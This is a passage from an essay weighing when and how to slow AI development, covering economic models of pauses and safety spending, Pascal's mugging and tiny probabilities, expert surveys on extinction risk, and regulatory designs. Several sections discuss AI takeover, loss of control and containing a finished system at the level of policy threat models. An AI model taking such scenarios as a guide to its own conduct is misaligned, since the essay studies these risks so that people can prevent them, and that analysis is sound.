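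The model also leaves out safety research, so waiting cannot make AI less dangerous in it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to allow for a pause. After a later correction, his results include cases where pausing is the best choice.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI. The paper begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. In response, the country gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by staying at home. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

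In the main case of the March 2025 draft, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. He concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, then varies the assumptions.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
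|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

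These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. He values eliminating all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' GDP and eliminates only two thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the safety was worth to them. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. Including all ten years in the cost would reduce the best spending in the main case to zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than 50 cents' worth of safety. A 5% risk would still justify spending about 8% of GDP a year.

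The willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk doesn't depend on that part of the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person. At the official value of a life, this would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by more than 0.06 percentage points, about a sixteenth of a 1% risk. Safety researchers might well achieve that, since they have so far worked with far less money. But nobody, including Jones, has data on how much spending on safety reduces the risk. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

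### The people who die in the meantime

Unlike spending on research, a pause delays the benefits of AI. About 3 million Americans die each year. If superhuman AI would have saved half of them, a one-year delay would lead to 1.5 million preventable deaths. By Shulman and Thornley's method, the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.45 percentage points to be worthwhile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such deaths should dominate the decision for people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. With a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching it now lengthens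 the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%.

He doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk, because people could wait for a safer system. But each year of waiting gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying first. In his basic model of timing, the best delay depends on how dangerous the system would be today and on how quickly researchers reduce that danger. His formula gives these delays:

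| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an immediate launch, even at a 50% risk, because waiting would lose more lives to old age than the added safety would save. Very fast progress favours only a short delay, because the safety work is soon finished.

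In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest just after someone builds the first AGI, when they can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He adds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a society that gave priority to the worst off should move faster still.

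This plan requires someone who can hold a finished system safely and decide when to release it. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that even a leading company may fail to contain such a system. Bostrom also says that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so unless those rivals agreed to pause too, the pause might end before researchers had learned much.

The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly favours rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than a young person does. On the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the paper's calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral view and wouldn't endorse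 that part alone.

### Why the answers differ

| | What they count | What they leave out | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Risk of death over the next decade | People not yet born | Every precaution that passes a cost-benefit test |
| Jones on growth | Consumption, length of life, extinction | Safety research | Using AI only if the risk is below a limit |
| Jones on spending | Deaths of people now alive, cost of safety work | The option of delay | At least 1% of GDP a year in most cases |
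| Bostrom | Length and quality of life of people now alive | People not yet born | Haste until AGI, then a short pause |

None of these calculations includes the loss of the ability to choose. A permanent dictatorship that killed nobody and kept its subjects rich would count as harmless in all of them. Bostrom notes that people might accept a higher risk of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction, since such a system might leave them alive. The results therefore apply to catastrophes that kill people, and someone who fears lock-in for other reasons would have to add a value for it.

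Discounting changes the weight of the danger from AI very little, because the danger is supposed to come soon. At 3% a year, a death in ten years still counts for 74% of a death today. But most of the benefits Bostrom expects lie centuries ahead, and discounting removes almost all of their value. In his comparison of launching now with never launching, a 3% rate lowers the largest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%, or to about 7% if only one person in ten received the life-extending treatment. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting also moves the best launch date under his formula from now to 29 years from now.

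A lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution, though. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the largest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. The 91% figure is so high partly because people in the model keep having children at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In another example, where the number of births is fixed and lifespans double, the largest acceptable risk is 50%.

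When AI should be built depends most on whether unborn people count. Bostrom left an analysis that includes them for future work, which he said "might never get done" on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers time to make AI safer but also prolongs the period in which people face other threats without its help. Delay therefore tends to lower the total danger if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined.

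Suppose other threats have a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, which is more than Ord's estimates for pandemics and nuclear war together. Suppose also that building advanced AI today would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and that this risk falls by 10% a year. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, people would have to wait about 36 years, which would bring the total chance of extinction to about 2%. With the same figures for AI, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months and leaves a 19% chance of extinction. But roughly 2 billion people would die during the longer wait, and successful AI might have saved many of them. Shulman and Thornley's claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis achieves almost as much safety may hold for vaccines, but it wouldn't hold in this example.

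All of these answers also depend on how much precautions lower the danger, which is much harder to measure for superintelligence than for vaccines. More safety research might even lead developers to take larger risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish developers would accept more. Better safety methods could therefore persuade a reckless developer to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

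A government could begin with a smaller programme. At the official value of a life, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by more than about 1 in 470,000. That sounds easy to achieve, but nobody could tell from the results whether the programme had succeeded or had no effect.

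## How small a probability still deserves action

Cost-benefit analysis can justify spending $10 billion to lower the probability of a disaster by 1 in 470,000. The same arithmetic can justify acting on a chance of 1 in a billion, or of 1 in 10²⁰ (a one followed by twenty zeros), if the possible loss is large enough. Many people suspect that this reasoning fails at some point as the probabilities shrink. Whether it does depends partly on where the probabilities come from.

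Insurers and engineers deal with chances of a few percent every day. About 1 in 20 insured American homes has a claim each year, so insurers can check their estimates against the record. An estimate of a one in a million chance is harder to check, but it can still rest on evidence. Astronomers use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and engineers test an airliner's parts separately to work out how often they will all fail together.

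A chance of 1 in 10²⁰ can't be estimated from observed frequencies. Someone who had run a trial every second since the Big Bang would still have less than a 1% chance of having seen such an event. The chance of a mistake in calculating such a number is also far larger than the number itself. If the reasoning has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error, the result is the event's probability only on the assumption that the reasoning is correct.

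### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines the mathematician Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet anyway and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise he made tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal's expected gain is

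(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem in 2007. Pascal can't escape it by assigning a smaller probability, because the mugger can always raise his offer. Pascal would be safe if his belief in a promise fell at least as fast as the promise grew, as it did with the money. That seems reasonable for promises from a stranger in an alley, but it isn't a general rule. Estimates of how many people could live in our galaxy come partly from astronomy, and doubling such an estimate doesn't always make it half as believable.

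*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging in which the mugger doesn't claim magical powers. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and points out that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's whole future. A campaigner could argue in the same way that any donation, however unlikely to help, is worthwhile if it might prevent a dictatorship that would last a trillion years.

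Pascal could reply that some other being might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. Critics made a similar objection to the real Pascal, who had argued that people should believe in God for the chance of an infinite reward. They replied that many gods were possible, including one who punished believers. But in Bostrom's story, Pascal should keep his wallet only if the reward for refusing is more than 99% as likely as the reward for paying. If both rewards were a thousand times larger, the figure would be 99.999%.

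### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

It is hard to find a theory that refuses the mugger without causing trouble elsewhere. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 693 swaps, the ticket is about as likely to fail as to work. After 50,000, it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

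Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of risky choices has to accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions:

- Recklessness: a tiny enough chance is never a reason to refuse, so people should give up any sure thing for a minute chance of something sufficiently better.
- Timidity: at some point people may refuse a swap that lowers their chances very slightly, however much it would add to the prize.
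- Intransitivity: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Plain expected value is reckless unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

The same problem arises with losses. A reckless government would accept a certain disaster to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid government would sometimes prefer the risk of a vastly worse disaster because it was very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend here, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many others have come before it.

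If timidity comes from a limit on total value, it also has the odd result that any improvement is worth less the closer the world already is to that limit. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then be trivial because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. He describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain by paying for mosquito nets or fund research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. He thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but says that people's intuitions about small chances are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong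 1 time in 100 as on evidence wrong 1 time in a million.

He also argues that people who reject fanaticism become inconsistent. Suppose someone would give up saving one life for certain to get a one in a million chance of saving a billion, but would never give up saving a thousand for certain to get a one in a million chance of saving any number. The second choice can be the first with the numbers of lives multiplied by a thousand, so it is strange for her answer to change. She could avoid this by refusing to trade even the smallest certain benefit for such a chance. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where she prefers a trivial benefit at the higher probability to an enormous benefit at the lower one.

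These drawbacks are real, but the experiments show only that people mishandle chances like 1%, not that they are wrong to ignore 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments for fanaticism work only against crude alternatives, and that the others raise problems for fanaticism too. He compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects but fails at very high speeds. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, similarly treats the theory as a tool that people may stop using when the values become huge. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how huge the values must be.

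### Where to draw the line

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. People have disagreed for centuries about which probabilities are small enough. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because he thought reasonable people ignored that chance. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks the choice is partly subjective. With this threshold, Pascal could keep his wallet, but he would have had to hand it over if he had put the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at 1 in a quadrillion.

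A high threshold leads people to ignore dangers that add up. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that a British pedestrian who doesn't look before crossing a road has an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Buffon's rule lets her ignore it. But if she crossed once a day for 80 years without looking, she would have about a 1 in 5 chance of serious injury. A government could make the same mistake by dividing a safety programme into hundreds of small measures and dismissing each one.

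The result can also depend on how finely people divide up the possible outcomes. The chance of rain tomorrow may be 50%, while the chance of any exact amount of rain is minute. Someone who ignored every unlikely amount would conclude that it wasn't going to rain. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the whole range, except to break ties. However, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of such a rule either leads back to fanatical choices or makes people's preferences circular.

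Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more promising suggestion: consider the evidence as well as the size of the number. Evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for something extremely unlikely, and sometimes that is a good reason to round the probability down to zero. On this approach, the mugger's promise doesn't count, but a one in a million chance of an asteroid strike still does, because astronomers have evidence about asteroids. The approach can also dismiss real dangers that nobody has evidence for yet. Nobody had evidence in 1950 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, so people who round a danger down should be ready to reconsider it when they learn more.

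### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that catastrophes can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis even outside thought experiments such as Pascal's mugging. His "dismal theorem", published in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, concerns dangers with a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

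Suppose each loss is ten times as large as the one before. In the fat-tailed case below, each loss is a fifth as likely as the one before, and in the other case it is a twentieth as likely.

| Loss | Chance with a fat tail | Adds to expected loss | Chance with a thinner tail | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 4 | 1 in 400 | 0.25 |
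| 1,000 | 1 in 125 | 8 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 625 | 16 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0625 |

With the thinner tail, the expected loss never exceeds 1, however many rows the table has. With the fat tail, each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the expected loss is infinite, even though the chance of losing nothing is 75%.

Weitzman thought climate change might be like this because scientists have to judge how extreme the climate could become from a limited record, which can't rule out that extremes are more common than they have seemed. He also assumed that the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption falls towards zero. Together these assumptions imply that society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but took the theorem as a warning that the answer may depend mainly on what economists assume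 about the worst cases.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit. People who valued things that way would pay almost any price to remove the slightest chance of ruin, and nobody does this. Nordhaus added that warming would lead to ruin only if several things went wrong together, including governments failing to respond as they learned more.

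Nordhaus seems right that the possible loss is finite. At the official American value of a life, the death of everyone now alive would cost about $114 quadrillion. Weitzman's warning still applies when losses have a ceiling, because the expected loss depends on the ceiling, and an economist who can't justify the ceiling can't justify her estimate. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is 34 if no loss can exceed 10,000, and 142 if the ceiling is a million.

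### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

Weitzman mentioned runaway computer systems among the other dangers that might have fat tails. But the experts who worry about AI don't usually consider catastrophe a remote possibility.

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey, conducted in December 2024, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies. In one question, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.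 Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These answers cover disempowerment as well as death, so they aren't estimates of extinction alone. They may also misrepresent the field. The AI Impacts *FAQ* (2024 and later) reports that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached the final page, so few people quit partway through, but this doesn't account for those who never began. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in that round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also stayed away, the median is too high. On the other hand, the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants, so their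 researchers, some of whom are very worried, are probably underrepresented.

One of them is Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same week the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate". These two figures may not be independent. Irving's estimate of about 50% is far higher. Forecasters with good records on other subjects have tended to be less worried. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median forecaster in this group gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. Both figures predate most of the recent progress in AI.

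### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hinton also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Humanity's survival wouldn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, and nobody would be left to score the forecast after extinction.

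The wording of the question also strongly affects the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave far lower chances of extinction when asked for odds, alongside examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, than when asked for percentages. Someone who has never thought about the subject may write "5%" to mean "unlikely".

It would be foolish to treat the difference between 8% and 12% as information, but governments rarely need that much precision. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions, for example, would be worth funding even if Ord's estimates were ten times too high. The case for a pause of several years depends more on the probability, because a pause costs more. People can also agree that something should change without agreeing on a figure. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026)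 reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

To put the danger at one in a million, a sceptic would have to be, for example, 99.9% confident that nobody will build superhuman AI this century and 99.9% confident that it would do no great harm if somebody did. Few people could defend either figure. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained in microbiology, tells Scripps News that making a deadly virus takes many delicate steps and would more likely fail than succeed. This is a good reason to lower an estimate that depends on engineered plagues, but not to lower it to 1 in 10²⁰, especially since a plague is only one of the ways people might lose control.

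AI catastrophe therefore falls between house fires and the mugger. The estimated probabilities are as large as the ones insurers deal with, but no record of past cases supports them. There is some evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face, and more may come, though the estimates could still be badly wrong. A permanent world dictatorship has less evidence behind it but, unlike the mugger's claim, doesn't require magic.

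### Thorstad's arithmetic

Reducing a large danger isn't always enormously valuable. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such calculations contain mistakes.

One of them, he argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), is to confuse the danger over all of time with the danger this century. Suppose so many lives would be possible only if people survived for a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, they would have to keep the average danger below about 2 in a million per century. Ord puts the danger this century at about 1 in 6. A change that looks tiny over a billion years therefore requires an enormous reduction in the average danger per century.

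In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that people who think the danger is high have less to gain from reducing it than they suppose, because a civilisation that survives this century will have to survive the next one too. The table gives the expected number of extra centuries gained by removing a tenth of this century's danger.

| Danger this century | Danger in every later century | Centuries gained |
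|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 200 |

If the danger is the same in every century, reducing this century's danger by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of one century, whether the danger is large or small. The reduction is worth an astronomical amount only if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be very safe. Thorstad doubts that the people who believe this have good enough reasons.

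If AI could make a social order last for millions of years, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, it could also keep the risk of extinction very low for that long. But the order might be a bad one, in which case its survival might be worth little or nothing. Anyone who relies on astronomical estimates of the future's value therefore needs to defend both the stability and the quality of that future.

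### What remains without fanaticism

Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect the value of saving people alive now, and most of the case for early action doesn't depend on fanaticism. The main exceptions concern how people treat their own small contributions.

| Rule | The mugger's promise (1 in 10 quadrillion) | A step that lowers the danger by 1 in a million | A 5% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | Counts | Counts | Counts |
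| Ignore anything below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| Ignore anything below 1 in 10,000 | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

The middle column matters because hardly anyone can lower the danger much alone. Suppose 10,000 researchers together reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them lowers it by 1 in a million. If they all followed Buffon's rule and ignored their own effect, none of them would do the work and the danger would remain at 10%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting. One vote very rarely decides an election, but few people think that voting is a case of Pascal's mugging.

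The comparison holds only if the whole group has a reasonable chance of success. If 10,000 researchers together could lower the danger by only 1 in 10²⁰, adding up their efforts wouldn't help. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen also rejects the argument that people may ignore existential risks because each person is unlikely to make a difference. A government has less excuse than an individual for making that argument, since it decides for the whole group.

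Without fanaticism, though, nobody can justify unlimited sacrifices by pointing to trillions of possible descendants. A campaigner who wants a country to spend half its income on a measure with a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of working would need another argument. Shulman and Thornley objected that voters would never accept such demands, but people who reject fanaticism can also say that the demands are mistaken.

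People who reject fanaticism still have to decide how long to wait for safer AI, because the extinction risks in the earlier comparison of short and long waits were large enough that even Buffon would have counted them.

A government also cannot dismiss the danger by imagining an equally terrible result of acting against it. Opposite scenarios cancel only when people have no more reason to expect one than the other, which may be true of rival muggers and of effects a million years away. A pause or a strict system of control could also go badly wrong within a few years, and the chance of that may be several percent too, but people can examine how it might happen and compare it with the danger from AI itself.

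## Whether early action closes off choices of its own

Rules become entrenched much as technologies do. Companies set up departments to comply with them, officials build careers on enforcing them, and those who benefit lobby to keep them. Acting early to prevent lock-in may therefore cause it. The argument's last premise holds as long as some measures keep more choices open than they close, and proposals for AI differ greatly in this respect.

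### Rules that fix the wrong standard

Regulators who write detailed rules early have to base them on the technology of the day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its rules largely for light-water reactors, so a company with a different design had to seek exemptions or work out how the rules applied to it. The rules didn't make light-water reactors dominant, but they made that dominance harder to challenge. In 2019 Congress told the commission to produce rules suitable for any design by the end of 2027.

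MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that early decisions about protocols and legal liability still shape the internet, and that the main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. They take this as a reason to set good rules early, but it is equally a reason to fear that bad rules set early may last as long.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be a poor standard. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If a law adopted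 this measure, developers would have a reason to pursue the kinds of progress it misses. Legislators could reduce the danger by putting only the goal in the law and letting an agency replace the measure.

Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, but one with $100 million would spend half. Exempting small companies would solve this, but a dangerous system built by a small company could then go untested and unaudited.

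*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), from NPR, quotes critics who fear that a slowdown could strengthen the leading AI companies just as others are trying to catch up. That depends on who has to slow down. A rule that holds every company at its present level keeps the leaders in front, but one that slows only the leaders lets the others get closer.

A national law can do more damage than a local one because it leaves nobody in the country free to try something else. Dario Amodei wants a federal AI law that lets American states pass stricter ones and doesn't protect compliant companies from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If states passed their own laws, following several sets of rules would be expensive for companies, but people could compare the results.

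### Measures that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The United States has often used these clauses, with mixed results.

| Measure | Who had to act to keep it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on many semi-automatic weapons, 1994 | Congress, after ten years | Congress let it lapse in 2004 |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | Congress, after four years | Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 |
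| National emergency over Iran, 1979 | The president, every year | Every president since has renewed it |

Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, after students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. An expiry date is a weak check when the person who holds a power can also renew it, so a government that took emergency control of AI companies should have to ask the legislature for more time.

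But a sunset clause also lets a company that dislikes a safety rule end it by delaying a single vote, even if the danger hasn't passed. This matters for AI because the danger may grow over time. It may be better for a rule to change with the evidence, as the guidelines after Asilomar and the cuts under the Montreal Protocol did. Somebody then has to judge the evidence, and a developer that judges its own evidence has an interest in the conclusion.

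Limited trials are another way to keep a measure reversible. In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months, stopped, and then held a referendum. Traffic into the centre had fallen by about a fifth. A narrow majority in the city voted to bring the charge back, although most residents had opposed it before the trial. If the city had voted no, the money spent on equipment would have been wasted. Most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes rejected the charge, so the result depended partly on whose votes counted. Whoever designs a trial of an AI rule could likewise influence the outcome by choosing where to hold it and what to count as success.

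### Control in one place

Some people want to merge AGI development into a single project, so that developers no longer have a reason to cut corners on safety to beat competitors. One project would also be easier to inspect and to stop. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it could concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it. A government that took control of the leading companies to prevent an AI takeover might use their systems to stay in office.

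They would rather spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keep advanced AI available to many parties. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if, say, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. A system that refused to help anyone seize power would offer some protection even if one organisation controlled it. Dispersal allows more parties to race, make mistakes or have their models stolen. It still seems better where it is practical, because people can merge several projects later but may be unable to break up one that controls the police and the army.

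MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose that the United States and China agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since the average share is the same and the guarantee removes the risk of getting nothing. The two sides can make this bargain only while neither knows who will win, because afterwards the winner would have little reason to share.

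The treaty would therefore need some way to bind the winner, such as military AI built to obey the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. Negotiators could let the two countries end it together, but it would protect neither country if one could leave without the other's consent.

### Stopping while others carry on

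A careful developer that stops may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose the careful developer is nine months ahead, and whoever launches a superintelligence first decides the outcome. The careful developer's system would have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe after a six-month pause, and a 6% chance after a twelve-month pause. The careless developer's system would have a 20% chance. If the careful developer pauses for twelve months and the other carries on, the careless one launches first. With a probability *p* that the other developer stops too, the longer pause is safer than the shorter one only if

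6*p* + 20(1 − *p*) < 8,

which requires *p* to be above about 86%.

However, the lead is hard to measure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. thezvi argues that the American lead is larger if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. A developer that copies the leader's methods has less to copy when the leader stops.

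MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to slow an intelligence explosion. One is for the leading country to build a long lead and use it to proceed carefully at the most dangerous time, but that lead would also give it the chance to dominate everyone else. Another is for governments to require safety tests before a company releases a model, but without an international agreement, such rules might only help countries that ignored them.

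The third way is to start earlier. If researchers found the easy improvements in AI software now, fewer would remain for AI systems to find later, and the fastest period of change might be slower, which would give people longer to adapt. But starting earlier would also bring the danger sooner, and any company that wanted to rush could use it as an excuse. Starting earlier is also hard to combine with a pause, so governments would have to know which was right before choosing.

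### Protective technologies first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect people. Ord endorses the idea, partly because it may be easier to speed up a vaccine than to stop a weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse would speed up AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise governments. Speeding up these tools doesn't require banning anything, so the main loss is what the money and talent could have done elsewhere.

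However, many technologies both protect and threaten people. AI surveillance could catch terrorists making a biological weapon, but it could also catch dissidents. In 2026, while testing the company's defences, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. An attacker with similar agents could have found it and run code on other people's computers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A protective technology therefore has to be both developed and delivered to its users before the threat arrives.

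Companies can also misuse the idea by describing their ordinary products as protective. A funder can guard against this by asking who would gain most if everyone had the technology. Better masks and air filters give attackers almost no help, while a program that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

### Preparing to stop without stopping

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules. The two positions are compatible, because a government can't order a pause that nobody knows how to carry out or check.

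MacAskill and Moorhouse favour if-then commitments, in which a developer or government promises to take certain steps if a test reveals a dangerous ability. Until then, they only have to design and run the tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on a clear trigger for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, people may accept each small advance and never decide that the situation has become serious.

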